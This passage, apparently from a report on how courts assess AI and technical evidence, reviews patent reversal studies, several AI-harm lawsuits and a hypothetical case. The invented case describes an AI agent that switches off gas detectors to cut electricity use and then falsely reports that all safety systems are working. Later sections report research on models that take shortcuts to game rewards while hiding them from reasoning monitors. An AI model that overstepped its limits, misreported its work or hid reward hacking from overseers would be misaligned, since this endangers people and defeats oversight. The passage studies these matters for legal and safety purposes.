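The benefits of courses are uncertain, but judges might still learn by deciding cases. Patent cases are a good place to look for evidence of this, because judges must repeatedly work out what an unfamiliar technology does. A patent ends with "claims", sentences that define the invention, and the judge decides what their words cover. If someone appeals, the Federal Circuit reviews that interpretation.

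Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, gathered 952 of these appeals, decided between April 1996 and June 2007, which included rulings by 453 federal district judges. He checked how often the Federal Circuit overturned or sent back at least part of a judge's decision because the judge had misread a claim.

| Judge's earlier appeals on reading claims | Appeals | Overturned or sent back |
|---|---:|---:|
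| None | 453 | 29.6% |
| One | 197 | 27.4% |
| Two | 106 | 30.2% |
| Three | 56 | 28.6% |
| Four | 30 | 50.0% |
| Five or more | 72 | 27.8% |

The jump at four reflects 15 cases out of 30 and may well be chance. Otherwise the rate hardly changes. Busy courts had no obvious advantage either. The district that includes Los Angeles had the second-largest number of these appeals, and the Federal Circuit overturned 43.5% of them. It overturned 21.1% of those from western Wisconsin, which had far fewer.

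Schwartz suggests three explanations. The rules for reading patent claims may be too vague to give one right answer, trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn, or the Federal Circuit may explain its decisions badly. The rules he describes often conflict, which makes the first and third explanations more convincing than the second. One trial judge, Marsha Pechman, said of the high reversal rate that "you might as well throw darts".

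His data can't rule out a modest benefit from practice, because the most experienced group had only 72 appeals and its true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 40%. But Schwartz's *Courting specialization* compared ordinary federal judges with judges at the US International Trade Commission, a trade agency that hears many patent disputes, and found no evidence that the commission's more experienced judges read patent claims more accurately. Baye and Wright also found no benefit from experience in antitrust cases, although most of the judges they studied had very little.

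Judges with technical education have not clearly done better in this research. Baye and Wright report that Kimberly Moore, who later joined the Federal Circuit, found no difference in how often its judges with and without technical backgrounds reversed trial judges. Her finding doesn't show which group was more often right to reverse.

Congress was considering a patent pilot programme when Schwartz wrote, and he warned that his results undermined much of the argument for it. The programme began in 2011 and lasted ten years. Judges in selected districts volunteered to take more patent cases, and their colleagues could pass cases on to them. The law required the Administrative Office of the US Courts, in consultation with the Federal Judicial Center, to compare the two groups' speed and reversal rates. That comparison can't isolate the effect of practice, because the judges who volunteered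 probably already liked patent cases, and the cases their colleagues passed on may have been unusually hard.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of accuracy

The share of patent claim readings that led the Federal Circuit to overturn a decision or send it back fell from 41.6% in 2004 to 19.4% in 2006. Trial judges can't have halved their mistakes in two years. Reversal rates also depend on the Federal Circuit's approach, which it restated in 2005, and on the mix of cases, which changes from year to year. Anderson and Menell (2013) note in *Informal Deference* that even some of the Federal Circuit's own judges criticised how often it overturned these rulings.

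The reversal rate also depends on how freely appeal judges may disagree with trial judges. During Schwartz's study, the Federal Circuit could reconsider a trial judge's reading of a patent claim from scratch. In 2015 the Supreme Court told it to accept trial judges' findings on disputed technical facts unless they were clearly wrong. Such a rule can lower the reversal rate even if trial judges have learned nothing. In *Pre-Markman Reversal Rates*, Schwartz puts the range over the years at 20% to 45%, so a study of judicial skill could get very different results depending on the period it covered.

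Researchers must also choose what to count. Suppose a new judge makes 100 rulings, the losers appeal 40, and the appeal court overturns 12. An experienced judge also makes 100 rulings, but they are clearer, so the losers appeal only 20 and the court overturns six. The court overturns 30% of each judge's appealed rulings, as in most rows of Schwartz's table, but the experienced judge has half as many reversals. Schwartz doubts that this matters much in patent cases, because an appeal is cheap compared with what is at stake, so the losing side will usually appeal whoever the judge was. Baye and Wright avoid the problem by counting appeals per ruling, but an appeal is an even less direct sign of error than a reversal.

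Whether a ruling survives appeal is a poor measure of accuracy in the cases from earlier sections. Judge Alsup, who could program, would count as mistaken about Java in 2014 because the Federal Circuit overturned him. The court that convicted Seema Misra on Horizon's figures would have counted as correct for more than ten years. An appeal usually won't correct a false technical belief that nobody challenged at trial.

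### What carries over to machine learning

The surveys and experiments both show that many judges have trouble with error rates and study design, and they will probably have almost the same trouble in AI cases. A confound is the same flaw in a chatbot test as in a psychology study. Training seems to help judges with confounds, and what they learn will still apply when new models appear. A course on AI evidence should therefore probably spend more time on comparisons, sampling and false alarms than on how neural networks work.

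The studies of real rulings are less encouraging about teaching and experience, but they may apply less to AI cases. A patent judge may hear cases about a microprocessor, a heart valve and a detergent, and learning about one will help little with the next. A judge who hears five chatbot cases, by contrast, will face the same questions each time about model versions, standing instructions and random replies. But antitrust judges also see similar questions repeatedly, and their experience made no measurable difference.

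One reason may be that judges rarely find out whether they were right about the facts. A radiologist who suspects a tumour can check the biopsy result, but a judge who decides that a chatbot's filter would have stopped a dangerous answer normally hears nothing more unless there is an appeal, and then learns only what three other judges thought. If companies keep the old versions of their software, an independent laboratory could test the filter after the case has ended and send the judge the result. This would be too late to help the parties, but the judge could learn whether the finding was correct.

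The economics course is probably the best warning about how a course on AI could go wrong. Its teachers were eminent, its material was respectable and judges from both parties praised it, yet it moved their rulings in one direction. Without making any false statements, a course on AI taught mainly by developers could leave judges thinking that most accidents are an unavoidable part of progress, and one taught mainly by safety campaigners could leave them seeing every unexplained answer as negligence.

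Organisers of a course for judges could test whether it makes them better at assessing evidence or biases them against one side. If too many judges apply, the organisers could assign the early places by lottery and, before the second group starts, ask both groups to assess the same mix of sound and flawed expert reports. Half of the flawed reports would contain a mistake that helps the developer, and the other half a mistake that helps the injured person. If the trained judges caught more mistakes of both kinds and still accepted the sound reports, the course would have taught them to assess evidence better. If they caught more mistakes only when those mistakes helped one side, the course would have made them more suspicious of that side.

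## What AI-harm cases have so far asked judges and juries to understand

Judges and jurors in AI-harm cases have so far needed to know little about how models learn. In the best-known cases, they have dealt mostly with what a system did, what its maker promised and how people used it. Only one of the cases discussed here, about a Tesla, has led to a jury verdict on whether the technology was defective.

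### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is Tesla's name for features that keep the car in its lane and control its speed while the driver stays in charge. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and drove through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe hit two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

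McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family argued that Tesla was also to blame. According to Tesla's request to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), they alleged three design faults: Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't meant for, didn't make McGee pay enough attention, and didn't brake for the Tahoe.

The best evidence was the data the car recorded in the crash. Tesla had said it couldn't find this data, so the claimants' lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The company says the judge found no bad faith and complains that the jury still heard a misleading story about a cover-up.

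Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes records of how McGee used Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot warned him when it didn't detect his hands on the wheel, and after three warnings it shut off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and started again with Autopilot on, which took two and a half minutes on average. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

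The car's video, overlaid with what the software had recognised, was even more useful. It showed that the software had detected the road's edge, a pedestrian, the Tahoe and a stop sign 61 metres ahead, a little over two seconds away at 62 miles an hour. But the car gave no collision warning and never applied its emergency brakes.

Both sides hired experts to interpret this. The claimants had Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of the time could have avoided the crash. Before the trial, Bloom had to decide which of their opinions the jury could hear.

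| Expert evidence | What it rested on | Did Bloom allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moore: a one-week ban after each strikeout would have prevented the crash | The car's logs, his experience and conversations with Tesla owners | Yes |
| Moore: Tesla trained its customers badly | No account of what the training should have covered | No |
| Moore: unfinished "beta" software added to the danger | His statement that the opinion "speaks for itself" | No |
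| Cummings: the car should have warned McGee or braked | The video, McGee's testimony and Tesla's publicity | Yes |
| Harrington: tests by day at 25 miles an hour, approaching a target from behind | Conditions very unlike the crash | No |
| Harrington: tests by night at about 60 miles an hour, approaching a vehicle from the side | Conditions close to the crash, but with driver assistance switched off | Yes |

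Most of these rulings are sensible, and Bloom didn't need to be an engineer to make them. She could see that a slow test in daylight was little help in understanding a fast crash at night. She also noticed that Harrington's night tests were a fair comparison only if McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, which the parties disputed. She left that dispute to the jury and planned to tell jurors that driver assistance had been off in the test cars.

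Bloom's ruling on Moore's one-week ban is harder to defend. Moore had called his conversations with Tesla owners an "empirical study", though he had recorded no names or dates. Bloom agreed that this wasn't a study but let him rely on the conversations as experience, and she left the jury to decide how much several gaps in his reasoning should count against his testimony. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop judges from leaving such questions to the jury too readily. But the idea had other support, since Tesla later introduced a one-week ban.

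Nobody had to explain how Autopilot's neural networks recognised a stop sign. Tesla objected that Cummings didn't know enough about how Autopilot worked with the warning and braking systems. Bloom replied that Cummings didn't need to, because claimants in Florida can prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Moore had suggested reasons the car didn't brake, including the poor light and the angle of the Tahoe, but Bloom held that the reason didn't affect whether his opinion was admissible.

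Consumers' expectations depend largely on what the company tells them, and jurors can weigh evidence of both without technical training. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

The hardest question about causation was about McGee, not the software. Moore and Cummings both accepted that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, but they argued that he trusted the system too much and would have watched the road if he'd had to steer. No one could test this, so the jury had to infer what he would have done from his 23 strikeouts and his own testimony.

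Bloom also had help from federal investigators, who had been studying Autopilot crashes since 2016 and had concluded that pressure on the steering wheel was a poor measure of a driver's attention. Cummings relied on their findings, and Bloom cited them when she found Cummings's opinion reliable. A judge in a chatbot case would probably lack such help, because no agency investigates chatbot accidents in the same way.

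In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It had told Bloom that both experts were speculating and that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features they wanted. It had also objected to the jury hearing about other crashes and about Musk's predictions for future cars. Business groups support the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a joint amicus brief against making car companies adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, and lists the appeal as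 pending in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury mainly blamed the driver.

If the appeal judges reverse the verdict, they may do so because of the expert testimony, the other evidence or the size of the award. A reversal on any of these grounds would not mean that they found Autopilot safe.

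One verdict is also a poor guide to what other juries will do. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, and it has settled many other cases. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports one settlement from September 2026. Companies can choose to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach trial aren't a random sample.

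### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on the chatbots, and that the company had designed them to seem human and had not protected children. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company and its founders.

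In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product when Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not when they concerned the ideas it expressed. The companies had argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's replies as speech. Conway wasn't ready to accept this because they hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) should count as speech.

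Conway heard no experts at this early stage. She didn't need to know how the model worked to decide that an app without age checks may have a design defect. The speech question may depend more on the technology. A court could see a chatbot's replies as partly the developer's own expression if the developer's training choices shape everything it writes, but that is harder to argue if nobody at the company chose or foresaw a particular reply. Conway left the question open until there was evidence.

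The court won't hear evidence in that case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. No court decided whether the design was defective, whether it contributed to the boy's death, or whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning but don't have to. Because she had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, her ruling isn't evidence of how Character.AI behaved.

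### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including claims for design defect and failure to warn, both of which are pleaded in strict liability and in negligence. Under either theory, the Raines have to show that a defect or a missing warning contributed to his death.

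Their allegations range from things anyone could see on the screen to decisions that only OpenAI's staff know about. Garcia's did too.

| Allegation | Evidence that could test it | Would the court need evidence about training or internal testing? |
|---|---|---|
| The app didn't check users' ages properly (Garcia) | The sign-up process at the time | No |
| The company didn't warn users or parents of the danger (both cases) | What appeared on the screen and in publicity | Mostly no, though internal tests could show what the company knew |
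| OpenAI could have stopped conversations about self-harm but chose not to (Raine) | The tools it used to block other requests, and records of the decision | Some internal records, but not the weights |
| OpenAI rushed its safety tests to release the model sooner (Raine) | Test plans, results and staff emails | Yes, about testing |
| Training made the chatbot too agreeable or encouraged dependence (both cases) | Instructions to human raters, and tests of the model before and after training | Yes, about training and testing |

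The third row could be the easiest for a jury to understand. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and decided not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the allegation is true, jurors can ask why OpenAI made that choice. OpenAI might answer that ending a conversation could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. Psychiatrists would be better placed than engineers to assess that answer.

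The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. To use that number fairly, a court would need to know how often the system flags harmless messages, what OpenAI's staff and software did with a flag, and whether anyone could have acted in time. An expert could answer these questions from company records.

It will be much harder to prove that training caused the chatbot's behaviour. A model may agree with a user because human raters preferred agreeable replies, because of its standing instructions, or because a long conversation has given it hundreds of earlier messages to continue. If OpenAI has kept versions of the model from before and after a training stage, the Raines' experts could separate these explanations by running those versions on the same conversation, with and without the instructions. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI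 acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This acknowledgement makes it harder for the company to deny a problem, but it doesn't identify the cause or show what happened in Adam's case.

OpenAI denies responsibility, partly on the grounds that ChatGPT told Adam many times to seek help. No court has decided who is right. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the case with about a dozen similar ones for pre-trial purposes (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves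 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

The delay is frustrating for the families, but combining the cases should help the court understand the technology, because Schulman needs to learn about ChatGPT's safeguards only once. But the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge let a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself go ahead. Two courts may therefore hear evidence about the same product and reach different conclusions.

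A settlement in *Raine* would leave the same gaps as the one in *Garcia*, and an early dismissal could leave even more. If a judge ruled that ChatGPT isn't a product, for example, the product liability claims would fail before OpenAI had to answer questions under oath about its safety tests. A later reader could easily mistake the ruling for a finding that the tests were adequate.

### Mobley v. Workday

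Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's AI tools for screening applicants discriminate by race, age and disability.

Mobley's age claim relies on "disparate impact", meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it to. He therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone told the software to reject older people, or find the part of the model that does so. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let him invite other rejected applicants over 40 to join the case. She identified the critical issue as whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

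Experts can answer that question directly with statistics on outcomes, if they make the right comparisons. Suppose a screening tool recommends 20% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones, so the older group's rate is 70% of the younger group's. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb for race and sex that any ratio below 80% deserves attention. A gap this large could easily arise by chance with 50 people in each group, but almost never would with 10,000 in each.

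But the tool may still treat older and younger applicants for the same job identically, as in this invented example.

| | Applicants under 40 | Applicants aged 40 or over |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applied for shop jobs | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Recommended for shop jobs | 1,500 (30%) | 600 (30%) |
| Applied for management jobs | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Recommended for management jobs | 500 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Recommended overall | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 1,400 of 10,000 (14%) |

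The whole gap arises because more of the older applicants applied for management jobs, where the tool recommends fewer applicants of any age. An expert therefore has to compare people with similar qualifications who applied for similar jobs. If a clear gap remains, the court has good evidence that the tool disadvantages older applicants, even if nobody knows why. An expert could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the year of graduation. If the applications with the later year consistently scored better, that would be strong evidence that the tool responds to signs of age, and the expert wouldn't need access to the tool's weights.

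Workday objected that its tools work differently for different employers, and that one may train itself on each employer's own staff. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Lin didn't think this prevented the applicants from proceeding together. That was reasonable at such an early stage, but if the tool learned to favour young applicants at ten companies and treated everyone equally at ninety, the combined figures could hide the bias at the ten or wrongly suggest it at the ninety. After discovery, Workday can ask Lin to split up the group, and she will then need to know which parts of the system the employers share.

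Mobley can use statistics to prove the tool's effect on older applicants without explaining how the tool works, but Workday may need that explanation for its defence. Under US age discrimination law, a defendant can win by proving that a reasonable factor other than age explains the difference in outcomes. If Workday said that its tool favours applicants with recent experience of certain software, its experts would have to show that it does. Mobley's experts could then check whether the difference in outcomes disappears among applicants with the same experience.

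Much of the recent argument has been about law rather than software. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, according to HR Dive. The charitable arm of AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, asked to file an amicus brief for the other side, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge let the disparate impact claims continue and told Mobley's side to revise some others. The case was still in discovery that April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

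### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put a leading AI safety researcher in front of a jury, although it was not an injury claim. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaking their promises by turning it into a money-making business. He wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion.

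eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was Musk's only expert on AI technology. OpenAI tried to exclude him as unreliable. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected much of the request but barred his opinion on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI also objected to a slide Musk's lawyer had prepared that mentioned catastrophic risk. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge told the lawyers on 30 April that Russell couldn't discuss such scenarios.

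He was still able to tell the jury about racial and gender bias, job losses, misinformation and psychological harm to some chatbot users, The Business Standard reports. He also discussed cybersecurity threats and misalignment. Companies race to be first, he said, because whoever develops artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most tasks) would have a very big advantage. This was relevant to Musk's case because it gave jurors a reason why a company founded for safety might feel pressure to put speed first, though it couldn't show what Altman had promised Musk in 2015.

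The judge's remarks suggest that she kept extinction out of the trial because it had little to do with the dispute. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The chance of extinction doesn't affect whether OpenAI kept its founding promises, and a frightening number could have distracted the jury from that question. She did not rule that the risk is imaginary or that Russell's views on it are unscientific. In a case about whether a developer had taken enough care to prevent a disaster, the size of the risk would be central, and a judge would have to examine how an expert had estimated it.

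SecurityWeek reports that Musk raised the possibility in his own testimony that superhuman AI might kill everyone. Because of the restriction, the jurors heard about extinction from a party with a great deal at stake, but not from the witness who had studied it and whom OpenAI's lawyers could have questioned about his reasoning. Keeping both of them off the subject would have been more consistent.

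On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Russell's testimony about AI seems not to have affected the result, because it could not show when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans.

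### Who has needed to look inside the model?

No court in these cases has yet had to decide what a model's weights contain or why training produced a particular behaviour.

| Case | What the court has decided | Where its technical understanding came from | What could still require evidence from inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides | Tesla's design or warnings were partly to blame | Vehicle data, rival experts and federal investigations | Probably nothing, unless there is a new trial |
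| Garcia | Most claims could proceed | Garcia's allegations and legal argument | Nothing, because the parties settled |
| Raine | Nothing yet on who is right | No trial evidence yet | Why ChatGPT replied as it did, and what OpenAI's tests had shown |
| Mobley | Applicants over 40 can pursue the age claim together for now | Allegations about how the tools rank people | Whether employers share one system, and which factors explain any gap |
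| Musk | He sued too late | Russell's testimony, which the verdict didn't depend on | Nothing in the verdict on timing |

The table may make AI cases look easier than they are. Claimants' lawyers choose arguments they can afford to prove, and a missing age check costs far less to prove than a flaw in training. Companies also have good reason to settle before a court orders them to reveal how they trained and tested a model. The cases courts have decided so far are therefore probably the ones that needed the least technical evidence.

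*Benavides* also depended on unusually simple evidence. A car's position, speed and braking are physical facts, and jurors who drive already have some idea of what a car should do when it detects a stop sign. They have much less idea of what a chatbot should say to a distressed teenager in the third month of a conversation. If *Raine* reaches a jury, the jurors may not need to learn how the model works to decide whether OpenAI should have cut the conversation off, but they would need evidence of what the model's training changed to decide fairly that the training was defective.

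## How each approach would handle a misalignment case

A frozen-food warehouse cools its rooms with ammonia, a refrigerant that can burn people's lungs if it leaks. Gas detectors sound an alarm and start large extractor fans when they sense ammonia, and false alarms have been running the fans at night. The company rents an AI agent that can read the plant's sensors, change settings in its control software and write reports. The manager tells the agent to cut the month's electricity bill by 10%. The agent switches the detectors off, then reports that it has met the target and that all safety systems are working normally. Nine days later a valve leaks, no alarm sounds, and three visiting delivery drivers breathe in the gas.

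The drivers sue the warehouse company and the agent's developer. In the United States, the warehouse's own staff would mostly have to rely on workers' compensation. This case is invented, but it could raise the question of why training produced a particular behaviour, and that question has not yet come up in AI-harm trials.

Jurors can decide part of the claim without understanding machine learning. The warehouse company could have set its control software to block any change to a gas detector without a person's approval, and jurors can judge whether it was careless not to. The claim against the developer is much harder to decide.

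### What did the agent do?

The agent's log should contain the manager's instruction, every file the agent read, every command it sent and every reply it received. The control software keeps a separate log. Together, the two logs could support different accounts of what happened. The agent may have switched off the wrong equipment because a setting was badly named. The control software may have kept displaying "normal" after the detectors were off, so that the agent repeated a false status in its report. Or the agent may have received a clear message that the detectors were off and reported the opposite, which is the plainest case of misalignment. The drivers could win on any of these accounts, since a product may be just as defective if it switches off gas detectors by mistake.

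A court can examine the logs only if they still exist. In the New York copyright cases against OpenAI, the company's lawyer told the court that even material marked for deletion is kept for 30 days. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the New York Times, quote the statement in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of evidence. On that schedule, the record of the agent's change would disappear three weeks after the leak, when a driver might still be in hospital.

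Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the evidence in the New York cases, ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT repeats their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

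OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. OpenAI (2025) argued in its formal objection that at most 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.006%) could support the publishers' claim, and that the order sacrificed the privacy of millions of users. Wang rejected the proposal, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang thought sufficient: a much smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the lawyers could use them. There is a partial precedent for such a large disclosure. OpenAI (2025) noted in a letter to the court that Anthropic had offered 5 million prompts and replies, without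 filtering them for relevance, in a separate copyright case.

Wang accepted that chats without any of the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. In the warehouse case, the judge would have a simpler reason to order the developer to hand over records of uneventful runs too, because nobody can work out how often the agent switches something off from only the runs in which it did.

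The New York dispute got worse in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes her finding that the company had not properly prepared its technical witness. After a second round of questioning, the publishers filed their motion that July. They say that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for particular content when it had already done so, and that it deleted billions of conversations, some after Wang's order. When OpenAI handed over the 20 million logs, an AI tool had applied 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI later produced a version with fewer redactions.

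A publishers' lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It considers its conduct routine for a case this size (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the sanctions motion, so the deletions and false statements remain allegations.

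An agent's logs may be even easier to lose than a chatbot's. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and denied having control over its enterprise customers' logs. The warehouse's agent would probably run through an API or enterprise service like these, so the drivers' lawyers should send preservation demands to both companies in the first week. They should also be wary of accepting other logs in place of missing ones. OpenAI replaced more than a million deleted conversations in the New York sample, and the publishers complain that too few of the remaining conversations show ChatGPT looking things up online. If an agent's failed runs are more likely to go missing than its successful ones, replacing the missing runs at random will make the agent look safer than it is.

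American rules on lost records are fairly lenient. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can tell jurors to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. If the company was just careless, the judge can only remedy the disadvantage to the other side. Limits on discovery also protect claimants. SDNY Blog reports that Wang refused to make the Times hand over records of its own use of AI, because the case was about what the defendants had done. By the same reasoning, the developer could get every instruction the warehouse gave this agent, but not a list of the chatbots its staff use for unrelated purposes.

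### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The log might contain the sentence "The detector fans are the largest overnight load, so disabling the detectors meets the target." This is useful evidence because it shows what text came just before the command. But training shapes what a model writes as well as what it does, so the sentence may not explain why the agent acted, even though a lawyer would want to read it to the jury as a confession.

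Google found this out by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. In this small run, which was not part of any product, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning.

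These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut suggests that the model didn't take one. If a model never mentions a shortcut when it hasn't taken one, such reasoning would have cut the odds of a shortcut to about a ninth of what they were before anyone read it at the start of Google's run, but only to a little over a third by the end. A developer that points to its agent's innocent-looking reasoning should therefore have to disclose whether training ever penalised that reasoning.

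Ignoring the reasoning altogether would be the opposite mistake, since Google's model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The rates were lower in a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, who gave models questions that included a hint to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned doing so about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

Some developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a preservation order should specifically require keeping the original text. The American hearsay rule covers only statements by people, so it probably wouldn't keep that text from the jury. But a judge should warn jurors that a sentence beginning "I will" doesn't prove intent in the legal sense.

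### Was the agent defective?

An expert who wants to rerun the agent needs the exact weights. Storing them costs little, since a trillion weights at two bytes each fit on a two-terabyte hard drive, which costs less than an hour of most experts' time. The developer will worry far more about theft, because the weights may be its most valuable secret. It could keep the file and give the court a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The expert can recalculate the hash before testing to check that the weights are the same. The hash won't reveal changes to the standing instructions, the temperature, the agent's tools or the software that runs the model, so the order has to list those separately.

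Testing on the developer's premises has its own problems. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data only in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set-up in one room in San Francisco. According to the publishers, they had nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. Whatever the reason for the erasure, nobody should have to run a decisive test on an opponent's computers without an independent backup.

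In the warehouse case, the expert builds a simulated plant and starts the agent 1,000 times from the situation recorded in the log. In 41 runs, the agent switches off the detectors and reports that all is well. The expert then adds a standing instruction never to change safety equipment without a person's approval and runs the test another 1,000 times. The agent misbehaves in eight of those runs.

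Whether 41 in 1,000 amounts to a defect depends on the legal test. In many American states, the drivers have to show a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the danger without unacceptable drawbacks. An extra instruction seems to add almost no expense, but the expert should also report how often it makes the agent ask for approval, because a manager who gets fifty requests a day may stop reading them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the drivers can't use a safer version released after the accident to prove a defect, but the court may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the developer denies it.

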